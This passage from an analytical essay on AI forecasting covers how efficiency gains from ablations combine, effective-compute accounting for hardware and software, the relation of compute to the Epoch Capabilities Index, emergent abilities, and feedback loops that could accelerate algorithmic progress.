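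The LSTM comparison adds almost no new evidence. Its prediction of 21.7× is the same 3.55× multiplied by the retro transformer's lead of about 6× over the LSTM. Dividing the measured 7.9× by 1.33× also gives about 6×. Both rows of the first table therefore show the same shortfall, a factor of about 2.7.

Even that factor is uncertain. The 1.33× comes from scaling curves fitted to runs of at least 10¹⁶ FLOP, about ten times the compute at which the modern transformer reaches the target loss. Using individual training curves instead, a footnote puts the modern transformer's gain at 2.7× over the retro transformer and 5.9× over the LSTM. If the joint gain is 2.7×, it falls short of 3.55× by a factor of only 1.3. This comparison is probably fairer, since the ablations also used models of a single size.

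Uneven tuning may explain some of what remains. Most ablations tried only three learning rates at one size, far fewer than the scaling experiments. A model with an old component does worse than it should when it runs with settings chosen for a new one, which makes the new component look more valuable than it is.

### Adding changes and removing them

Suppose two processes each make up half the cost of a training run, and a new method for each one cuts its cost to a tenth. The run originally costs 50 + 50 = 100. With one new method it costs 5 + 50 = 55, and with both it costs 5 + 5 = 10.

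Together, the two methods cut the compute needed from 100 units to 10, a true joint gain of 10×. Adding either method alone to the old system cuts it from 100 to 55, a gain of 1.8×, and multiplying the two gains gives 3.3×. Removing either method from the new system raises it from 10 to 55, so each method appears to give a gain of 5.5×, and multiplying those gains gives 30×.

Each method is worth more when the other is already in place, because the process it leaves unchanged no longer dominates the total. The interaction term defined earlier starts from the old system, so it is positive here, at about +0.48. But a researcher who only removed methods would predict a 30× gain and measure 10×, and might conclude that the methods make each other less effective.

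With two changes, the two errors are always the same size. Write c₀ for the cost of the old system, c₁ and c₂ for the costs with one change each, and c₁₂ for the cost with both. Then

product when adding = c₀² ÷ (c₁ × c₂)

product when removing = (c₁ × c₂) ÷ c₁₂²

Multiplying these gives (c₀ ÷ c₁₂)², the square of the joint gain. So if the product from removing changes is three times the joint gain, the product from adding them is a third of it. The two changes therefore help each other when the joint gain falls short of the product from removal.

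Gains measured in sequence always multiply to the joint gain, because each is measured from where the last one ended. If a developer adopts the two methods one after the other, the first brings 1.8× and the second a further 5.5×, for a total of 10×.

*Compute Multipliers* (2023), a blog post on training efficiency, recommends that laboratories compare every new idea with the existing alternative at the same compute budget. A laboratory that does this, and updates its recipe after each success, can safely multiply the gains it measures together. Outsiders seldom see these measurements. According to the post, Dario Amodei considers such multipliers among Anthropic's most valuable secrets.

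Measuring the whole system at once also avoids the problem. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This figure is correct regardless of how the individual improvements interacted, but it doesn't show how they interacted.

### What the shortfall means

Gundlach and colleagues removed components from the modern transformer, so their predicted 3.55× corresponds to the 30× in the example. (One component may be an exception. An appendix describes the baseline as using GeLU, though the modern transformer is supposed to use SwiGLU, so the researchers may have measured that gain by adding the new component.)

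The paper's explanation also describes parts that depend on each other. It compares the ablations to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where the engine might do worse than it did in the Model T because the rest of the car no longer suits it. Replacing each modern part in turn would then make every part look more important than it was. This explains well why the ablations overshoot, but it describes a positive interaction. Starting from the Model T, a modern engine alone would improve the car little, and the full set of modern parts would improve it by more than the product of their separate gains.

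The result for two changes extends to any number of changes if they interact only in pairs. On that assumption, if each modern component were added to the retro transformer separately, the product of the gains would be 1.33² ÷ 3.55, or about 0.5×, so the components would tend to make the old transformer worse. With the footnote's joint gain of 2.7× instead of 1.33×, the product would be about 2×, which is easier to believe.

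Effects that involve three or more changes can break this symmetry. For example, three methods might each double efficiency alone, still only double it in any pair, and quadruple it when all three are combined. Multiplying the gains from adding each method alone gives a predicted gain of 8×. Removing any one method from the full set halves efficiency, so multiplying the effects of removal also gives 8×. The actual joint gain of 4× falls short of both predictions.

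The transformer experiments can't rule out something like this. Five changes can be combined in 32 ways, and the published comparisons cover about seven: the modern design, the retro design and the versions with a single component replaced. A more direct test would add each modern component separately to the retro transformer. Until someone runs that test, the more natural explanation for the shortfall is that the changes help one another, but this remains unproven.

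Either way, multiplying results from ablations exaggerates the total in this case, as the paper warns. The researchers therefore scaled down these gains in their reconstruction of algorithmic progress since 2012. Without that correction, their total of 3,360× would have been about 9,000×. But to estimate progress at small scale, they multiplied the 7.9× by published estimates for mixture-of-experts (2×), better datasets (3×) and better ways of dividing text into tokens (1.6×), which gives about 76×. They did not test any of these jointly.

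### Innovations that fix the same problem

Some innovations overlap. If a fault wastes half of a laboratory's compute and two methods each fix it completely, either one doubles efficiency, and so does using both. Multiplying their separate gains would give 4×, so the interaction term is −0.3. In an ablation, overlap has the opposite effect from mutual help. Removing one fix changes nothing while the other is still there, so each appears worthless, although together they doubled efficiency.

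The choice of optimizer is a real example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same step size for all of a network's parameters, while Adam adjusts the step for each one. A 2025 study by Srećković and colleagues, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, found that SGD can train transformers almost as well as Adam with the right settings, including the number of examples processed at each step. Researchers had long thought SGD was inherently worse for this. Switching to Adam and tuning SGD carefully are partly two ways of getting the same improvement, so multiplying their gains would count some of it twice.

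How far they overlap is less clear. Gundlach and colleagues used settings recommended by that study and still found a 1.67× advantage for AdamW, a close relative of Adam. They also note that most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers. If that was because Adam helped LSTMs less, then Adam overlaps with good tuning and interacts positively with the transformer. An innovation's interaction term therefore depends on what a developer combines the innovation with.

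### Hardware and software that only work together

Low-precision arithmetic is a clearer example of mutual dependence, and it involves two factors of the effective-compute identity. Suppose a new chip runs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic but is otherwise no better than the old one. A developer gains nothing from the chip if their training method fails with 8-bit numbers, and gains nothing from a method that works with 8-bit numbers if their chips process them no faster than 16-bit numbers. Together, the chip and the method double the speed of training.

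| Illustrative case | Product when adding | Product when removing | Joint gain | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the cost | 3.3× | 30× | 10× | +0.48 |
| Two fixes for one fault | 4× | 1× | 2× | −0.30 |
| 8-bit chip and 8-bit method | 1× | 4× | 2× | +0.30 |

The two innovations produce the twofold gain together, so an account of effective compute should include it only once. Training compute is the number of operations, regardless of their precision. If the 8-bit run does the same number of operations in half the chip time, FLOP per dollar doubles. Algorithmic efficiency stays the same as long as the model is equally good. A forecaster who also credits the training method with a 2× gain in algorithmic efficiency would wrongly get a total gain of 4×.

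If the lower precision does some harm, it reduces the algorithmic factor. A run that needs 10% more operations to reach the same loss has an algorithmic efficiency of 0.91, and the net gain is 1.8×. A forecaster can also count the gain too early, by using the chip's 8-bit speed while developers still train with 16-bit numbers. The extra speed is a hardware overhang until a method for 8-bit training exists.

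Gundlach and colleagues point out that Flash Attention, a way of computing the transformer's attention step, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, so it also belongs in the hardware factor. Adding chips can lower the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. In an example from *Compute Multipliers*, a cluster with 20% more chips is only 18% faster. A 20% gain in algorithmic efficiency avoids this loss, so it is worth slightly more than 20% more chips.

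The dependence can extend to a whole family of chips. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a statement, apparently from Anthropic, that each type of chip needs its own expensive software before it can run AI models. Adding a new type used to take dozens of engineers several months. When the company began using AMD chips, its model Mythos got Claude running on them in three days. A developer would have needed both the AMD chips and the software to gain any usable compute from them.

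### What a count of operations leaves out

Unlike the pairs above, whose gains eventually appear as more operations per dollar, some hardware improvements do not fit into the accounting. The clearest evidence concerns inference (running a trained model). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 that the growth in arithmetic capacity does not explain.

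Epoch AI's measure of agent capacity counts more than arithmetic. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, builds an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. These matter because a language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. Suppose the arithmetic for a token takes 1 millisecond and the fetching takes 4, with both happening at once. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would not produce tokens any faster. A new chip with twice the arithmetic speed and three times the memory speed would produce tokens three times as fast, but its FLOP per second would only double.

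The extra factor of 1.8 therefore comes from counting features of the chips that FLOP per second omits, not from separate gains combining to more than their product. A forecaster can't simply multiply training compute by 1.8, because training processes many tokens at once and depends less on how fast the chip can fetch parameters. Some of the gain may still reach training, because reinforcement learning requires models to generate many answers.

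The factor also depends on what the agents are doing. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the memory speed and capacity agent workloads need for each unit of arithmetic vary substantially with the model and the task. An agent that operates a computer may benefit from a new chip by a different factor than a chatbot does, so no single number can convert FLOP per second into useful work.

Benchmarks of complete systems avoid this problem by measuring the work directly. One, from the firm Artificial Analysis, replays real coding-agent sessions and measures how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt while still responding quickly enough. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* measures, among other things, the output per chip at a given response time and the cost of a million tokens. These tests measure the combined gain from chips, memory and software. To find how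 much of that gain comes from an interaction, a tester would also have to run the new software on the old chips and the old software on the new ones.

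## From effective compute to capability jumps

Effective compute measures what goes into a model, and a thousandfold increase in it need not make the model a thousand times better at anything. It might barely change the score on one test and raise the score on another from near zero to nearly 100%. Forecasting a jump in capability therefore requires a second relationship, between effective compute and some measure of what models can do.

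The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the usual measure. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, a statistical fit gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, so that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ECI − difficulty)))

A model should score 50% when its ECI equals the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how steeply the score rises around that point. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is at 162. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not compute, so any relation between ECI and compute is an empirical finding.

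### What a tenfold increase buys

To estimate how strongly AI feeds back into its own development, Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit of compute. A tenfold increase in compute is about 2.3 such units, so it adds about 15 points. They also assume that better algorithms raise capability exactly as extra compute does. On that assumption, three tenfold overhangs, worth 1,000× together, would add about 45 points, because the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

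A 45-point jump would be very large. Claude Fable 5 scores 36 points higher than GPT-4, which came out more than three years earlier. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. At that pace, gaining 45 points would take a little over three years.

The slope is much less certain than that pace. Cunningham and colleagues got it by regressing ECI on the logarithm of training compute across models in Epoch AI's data. They give no margin of error and mention no adjustment for release date. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope may include gains that came from methods. Small, efficient recent models lower the slope, because they score well with little compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) addresses this problem by estimating separate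 effects for date and developer, but it excludes reasoning models because its data do not cover the compute they use while reasoning. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists who produced the 6.5 figure describe their whole calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

Comparing models that share a training recipe avoids most of the confusion. Ho and colleagues estimated the slope within three Llama families. Their average, converted to the current scale with the two anchor models, is about 4 ECI points per natural-log unit of compute, or 9 points per tenfold increase. Epoch AI's current scores allow a rougher check. Meta trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B on the same amount of text, so the larger model used about ten times the compute, and it scores 15 points higher. The Llama 3.1 models give a lower figure.

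Time horizons offer another way to convert compute into index points. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues measured an elasticity of about 0.45, which implies that each tenfold increase in compute doubles the time horizon about 1.5 times and adds about 7.5 points to the index.

| Basis | ECI points per tenfold | ECI points per 1,000× |
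|---|---|---|
| Regression across models (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15 | 45 |
| Three Llama families (Ho and colleagues, converted) | 9 (range 7–11) | 28 (range 20–33) |
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 15 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 405 billion parameters | 8 | 24 |
| Time-horizon elasticity (Whitfill and colleagues, converted) | 7.5 | 23 |

The figure of 45 is therefore near the top of the range. If every 5 points doubles the time horizon, 45 points would lengthen a one-hour horizon to about 500 hours, and 23 points to about 24 hours.

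The yearly rise in the index can't settle the question, because the algorithmic part of the effective-compute growth rate is a residual whose size depends on the slope. At the illustrative growth rate used earlier, 15.6× a year, a slope of 15 implies a rise of 18 points a year and a slope of 9 implies 11, while the actual rise was 14. The earlier, non-reasoning models are harder to reconcile with a steep slope. Their leading score rose only 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If training compute had grown fivefold a year, a slope of 15 would give 10 points a year from compute alone. Either the slope was lower, or the leading models' training compute grew more slowly than that.

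All these slopes come from existing models, and most come from steps much smaller than 1,000×. The Llama 3.1 family covers a factor of about 50 in compute, and its gains shrink towards the top. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds 10 points, while going from 70 to 405 billion adds only 3.5. Whitfill and colleagues found a reasonable straight line over about four orders of magnitude, again with some levelling off at the top. Cunningham and colleagues think the relation has looked close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, which is the best reason to extend it. Still, a 45-point jump from Claude Fable 5 would end at 207, far above any model in the data. A model at that level should score above 99% on both of the benchmarks that Epoch AI uses to illustrate its method, so its scores would be almost the same as those of a model at 190.

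### A threshold that looks like synergy

Some abilities matter only once a model is good enough to finish a task. Suppose that a task requires 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's, or about 316 times as much, and that a developer has overhangs in chips, methods and data, each worth one order of magnitude.

| Overhangs released | Gain in effective compute | Orders of magnitude | Task possible? |
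|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 10× | 1 | No |
| Any two | 100× | 2 | No |
| All three | 1,000× | 3 | Yes |

Each of the three overhangs multiplies effective compute by 10, and together they multiply it by exactly 10 × 10 × 10, so the interaction term in effective compute is zero. But the task requires a gain of between two and three orders of magnitude, so every overhang fails alone, every pair fails, and only all three together succeed. Someone who saw only these results could naturally conclude that the combination had produced something that none of the overhangs contained. If the task required 1.5 orders of magnitude, any pair would be enough, and at 0.5 any single overhang would be enough and the other two would look useless.

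A developer could tell a threshold from real synergy by keeping today's methods and data and getting the whole 1,000× from chips. If the task becomes possible that way too, the threshold fully explains the new capability. If it remains impossible, the combination contributed something that total effective compute leaves out. The test works only if the developer has measured the value of the new methods and data on other tasks, because defining their value by the compute they save on this task would make the two routes match automatically.

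This test is hard to run at 1,000×, but smaller experiments provide some evidence. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies in which models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, tended to perform equally well on later tasks if they had the same pretraining loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a similar finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who also varied the network design. Loss and capability matched as long as the training data stayed fixed.

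These results suggest that chips and methods can largely substitute for each other in producing the same ability, but data may not be interchangeable with either. If new data covers a subject missing from the old dataset, a thousand times more training on the old dataset might never make a task that depends on that subject possible. Datasets are also difficult to compare. Lourie and colleagues found that, on a test of conversational question answering, which of two training datasets was better depended on the text they used to measure the loss.

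#### Thresholds in benchmark scores

Benchmark scores have softer thresholds, but can create the same impression. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but going from a score of 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Putting an invented model with an ECI of 115 into the formula, and giving it 15 points per release, produces these scores:

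| Overhangs released | ECI | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 0.2% | 8% |
| One | 130 | 4% | 23% |
| Two | 145 | 48% | 49% |
| Three | 160 | 96% | 76% |

On ARC-AGI, each of the three releases alone adds about 4 percentage points, for a sum of 11, but together they add 95. The effect is weaker on WeirdML, where the separate gains sum to 44 and the joint gain is 68. The pattern reverses for a model that starts at 145. One release raises its ARC-AGI score from 48% to 96%, so the other two can add only 4 more points. Whether a benchmark shows positive or negative interaction can therefore depend on where the model starts, even though the gains in effective compute and ECI are the same.

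### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities of language models were absent at small scales and appeared at larger ones, and they called these abilities emergent. Under the definition quoted in *Emergence* (2025), a model performs at chance until it reaches a certain scale, then well above chance. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic and word unscrambling among their examples. If many abilities have such thresholds, a forecast of average capability will miss them.

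Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from the way researchers score the answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, measures such as exact match show sharp jumps where the probability that the model gives to each token improves smoothly. A ten-digit sum illustrates why. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

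| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A forecaster tracking accuracy per digit would have had plenty of warning. The jump in correct answers still matters, because someone who needs the sum has no use for nine correct digits out of ten. The choice of metric can explain why a jump surprised people, but the model may still have become useful quite suddenly.

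Other jumps had little to do with scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models became sharply better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions the argument that larger models gradually get better at learning from examples in a prompt, and that training them to follow instructions brings out further abilities. A better prompt requires no training compute, so such a gain resembles the release of an overhang, where the model largely had the ability already but nobody had drawn it out.

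More recent work has not fully supported either side. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. Only some of the other 28 showed the sudden breakthroughs associated with emergence. The rest got worse with scale, went up and down, were too noisy to read or had no trend. The pattern could also change with the set-up. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another. *Small-Scale Experiments*, which reviews this literature, concludes that well-chosen metrics remove some but not all of the irregularity.

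Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that draws on both sides. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At each model size they repeated the training with hundreds of random seeds, which change a network's starting values and the order of its data. The runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned a method that worked for longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could easily have seen a sudden jump in performance.

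The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, so the metric was not the only cause. Networks also needed a minimum size of three layers, or two attention heads per layer, before any run succeeded, and most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes. In a second experiment, the researchers reset the last attention layer and output layer of existing language models and retrained each model 80 times, with multiple-choice questions making up 10% of the data. The copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one of which could not produce answers in the right format. All copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better.

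These models are small, and resetting the last layers is only a substitute for training a large model from scratch many times. But if frontier models behave similarly, the cutoff of 2.5 orders of magnitude in the threshold example is too sharp. In a more realistic version, with invented numbers, the task would have a 5% chance of becoming possible with one overhang, 30% with two and 90% with three. Some developers would then succeed with only two. Since each developer can afford very few runs at the largest scale, the third overhang could look essential or unnecessary by luck alone.

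### The same jump in less time

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that institutions can plan for AI progress because the overall trend is steady, even if particular abilities appear suddenly. This holds as long as the inputs also arrive steadily. At 1.19 orders of magnitude a year, models would cross the threshold at 2.5 orders of magnitude after about two years. If a developer released all three overhangs together, the first model to use them would cross it.

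A gradual rise also produces intermediate models that people can study. From September 2024 to June 2026, the leading ECI score rose from 137 to 162 through thirteen record-setting models, each of which gave regulators, security teams and employers a slightly more capable system to test. A sudden jump would leave out most of these intermediate models. Even with gradual progress, there is now less time to study each leading model before another overtakes it. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 held first place on the index for about a year, but as of July 2026 no later model had held it for much more than three months.

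Cunningham and colleagues give several reasons why the speed of capability gains matters, apart from the final level reached. Workers may find it harder to change jobs when many have to do so at once. Laws and regulators may fall behind, and developers have less time to put safeguards in place. They present these as plausible effects of a self-sustaining acceleration but don't measure them. The same reasoning applies to a one-off jump without feedback.

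Monitoring would help only a little. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method could detect a lasting doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where the pace had not changed.

Developers can recover some of the lost time by delaying public access. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that selected partners were already using it to find and fix flaws ahead of a public release. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations that June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The delay gave defenders time to repair their software before everyone else could use the model, without changing the model's abilities.

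## Feedback between capability, research and spending

A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally, including to help build the next one. Effective compute at any moment is still the product of its factors, but this use lets the level of one factor affect how fast another grows.

Better models help researchers find better algorithms, which produce better models. Better models also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, data and staff. Some of the new chips are used for training and some for experiments, which lead to better algorithms.

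### How loops combine

Cunningham and colleagues start with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. They apply it to algorithmic efficiency, A. The amount A rises in a year, Ȧ, depends on the number of researchers and on A itself, since earlier discoveries can make new ones easier or harder.

Suppose a 1% rise in A raises Ȧ by 0.5%, an elasticity of 0.5. The growth rate of A is Ȧ ÷ A, so it falls by about 0.5%. With outside inputs fixed, growth slows if the elasticity is below one, stays constant if it is exactly one, and speeds up if it is above one. Cunningham and colleagues call the last case self-sustaining acceleration. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below one, so steady growth has required increasing amounts of research effort.

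The next version of the model adds AI capability, C, which depends on A and on training compute. Capability now helps research too, which creates a loop from A to C to Ȧ. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities around it, because the change at each link is the input to the next. If a 1% rise in A raises C by 2%, and each 1% rise in C raises Ȧ by 0.2%, the loop has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

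Separate loops add, because they affect Ȧ at the same time. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

(effect of A on Ȧ) + (effect of A on C) × (effect of C on Ȧ) > 1

With the invented numbers above, the total is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and progress slows. If AI became 50% more useful to researchers, the loop's strength would rise to 0.6 and the total to 1.1. Full automation of research is neither necessary nor sufficient for the condition to hold.

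### A tenfold gain with and without feedback

Suppose a developer's algorithmic efficiency grows by half an order of magnitude a year, with chips and staff fixed. The developer then adopts a stock of unused methods that raises its efficiency tenfold. The table shows its lead over an otherwise identical developer without those methods. The numbers are illustrative.

| Effect of each tenfold gain on the pace of progress | Total elasticity | At release | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
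|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10× | 10× | 10× | 10× |
| 20% faster | 1.08 | 10× | 13× | 27× | 101× |
| 20% slower | 0.90 | 10× | 8.1× | 5.9× | 4.6× |

In the first row, the release raises efficiency but does not change how fast it grows afterward. In the second, the lead keeps widening. In the third, AI provides some help, but not enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The lead shrinks here because the developer has used up methods that its rival can still discover.

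Suppose the pace follows the second row and the developer releases three tenfold overhangs together. On the first day the gain is exactly 1,000×, so the interaction term is zero. After two years the lead is about 9,400×, which is 1.7 times the roughly 5,600× found by multiplying the leads from three separate releases. The difference is due entirely to feedback. The formula behind the second row cannot hold indefinitely, because efficiency would become infinite after 11 years even without a release.

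Unlike extra methods, extra chips raise capability without using up ideas, so they can speed up algorithm research even if the total elasticity is below one. With a direct effect of 0.5 and a loop of 0.2, ten times the training compute would eventually raise algorithmic efficiency by a further factor of 10^(0.2/0.3), or 4.6, compared with a developer without the chips. The total gain in effective compute would approach 46×, although growth would still be slowing.

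### Spending loops

Revenue and investment add further loops. Cunningham and colleagues combine three channels: AI's direct help with algorithm research, extra money for training compute and data, and extra money for the compute that research uses. If, for illustration, these had strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.18 after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, each would fall below one, the threshold for self-sustaining growth, but their total of 1.08 would exceed it. The second channel could pass one even without algorithmic progress, if revenue from better products paid for enough chips and data.

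The spending loop can run through a whole economy or within a single company. The company-level loop clearly exists already, since AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Its strength is hard to measure because investors finance much of the spending, based on what they expect models to earn later. Evidence for the economy-wide loop is weaker. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that the paper cites, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years.

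These loops are also slower than the research loop, and people can interrupt them. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI might also improve mainly at narrow tasks such as optimizing code, without getting much better at the work most customers pay for. Algorithm research could then accelerate while the spending loop stayed weak.

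### Is the research loop strong enough?

To compare the research loop with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three terms:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per log unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The paper assumes that efficiency and inputs both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. With the earlier slope of 6.5 ECI points, the middle term, which is the proportional increase in research effort per ECI point, must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, for gains to compound. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's total research effort by more than about 15%.

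Each extra point in a model's score is estimated to make engineers about 9% faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude, and the estimate spreads that factor of four over the 16 points. With this figure, the three terms multiply to about 0.56, well short of one.

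Every input to this calculation is weak. The fourfold figure comes from the staff's own judgement, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also describes how much faster people work, which is different from total research effort. If coding takes up a third of a researcher's time and becomes four times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.33 times faster. But an average over 16 points may understate what the latest point is worth, because recent models help with research much more than earlier ones did.

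The threshold is uncertain too. Keeping growth in research inputs at 3× a year but using other estimates from earlier sections gives these values:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Slope of 6.5 | Slope of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 15% | 25% |
| 10× a year | 7% | 12% |

An efficiency gain of 10× a year with a slope of 4 fits the observed rise in the leading ECI score best, and it puts the threshold at 12%. The combination that puts the threshold at 7% would mean that the loop is already strong enough, but it implies that algorithms alone add 15 ECI points a year. The leading score has risen by only 14 points a year, which would leave nothing for the growth in training compute to contribute.

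Research budgets offer another check. The paper's estimates imply that one ECI point is worth roughly as much to a laboratory as running 15–30% more AI researchers. If the laboratory divides its budget efficiently, the increase in total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Even at 30%, the laboratory would have to spend half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. Laboratories do not publish this share, but it is rising quickly at OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

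### The return parameter r

Other forecasters call the first of the three terms r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

Once AI can do all the research, this parameter determines whether progress accelerates. Doubling efficiency then lets the same chips do twice as much research, so the other two terms multiply to one and the condition reduces to r > 1. In this simple model, each doubling of efficiency takes about 15% less time than the last if r is 1.3, and about 35% more if r is 0.7. Many writers call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion, because it would happen without more chips.

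Tadepalli collects estimates of r from several fields:

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, mainly inference efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Tadepalli's own figure is the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5×) divided by the logarithm of yearly staff growth (about 2.4×). It mainly concerns the compute needed to run models, because that determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support.

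Tadepalli also argues that, until AI can do every research task, r > 1 is not enough for an explosion. If AI becomes more efficient but cannot learn new tasks, the work left to people limits progress. If it learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more work. An explosion therefore requires sufficiently fast progress in both capability and efficiency. The paper puts the return for capability at 3.45, well above the threshold of one, and the return for efficiency barely above one.

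Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. This figure depends on the assumed inputs and, according to the paper, should not be read as a probability. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

### Bottlenecks

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. That is a large omission, since only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Automated researchers could propose far more ideas, but they would have to share the same chips to test them.

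How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. In the following illustration, labour and experimental compute start out equally important, and only labour increases:

| Ease of replacing experiments with labour | Research effort with 10× labour | With 100× labour |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 1× | 1× |
| Difficult (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| Moderate (elasticity of 1) | 3.2× | 10× |
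| Perfect | 5.5× | 50.5× |

In the second row, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, so feedback would soon weaken. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute at AI laboratories to estimate how easily one can replace the other. Their estimates ranged from easy substitution to almost none, so their data don't show whether the compute bottleneck is severe or mild.

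AI may also help with only some kinds of improvement. In the earlier example, two processes each make up half the cost of training, so improving only one could never cut the total by more than half. Progress then stalls unless AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven help to cause growth spurts, in which the condition for acceleration holds for a time and then fails.

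METR found diminishing returns of this kind in a test on the NanoGPT speedrun. AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on a small task, so it is only modest evidence about frontier research.

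#### Methods that need larger training runs

Scale-dependent algorithms create a separate bottleneck, because some past efficiency gains came from using known methods in larger training runs. Estimates of r that count those gains as results of research effort are too high when training compute stays fixed.

Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks some estimates of r would rise if they used his guess of 10× efficiency growth a year instead of 3×, but fall if they excluded gains that depended on larger training runs. Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks and leans against an explosion, but still gives about a 15% chance to something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Better data might get around the bottleneck, because AI could help build new training tasks without larger runs.

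A literature review in Epoch AI's newsletter strengthens the case for a bottleneck. It found that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so researchers could not have perfected them in small experiments first. Forethought thinks scale dependence could be part of a plausible argument for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

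### Davidson's two calculations

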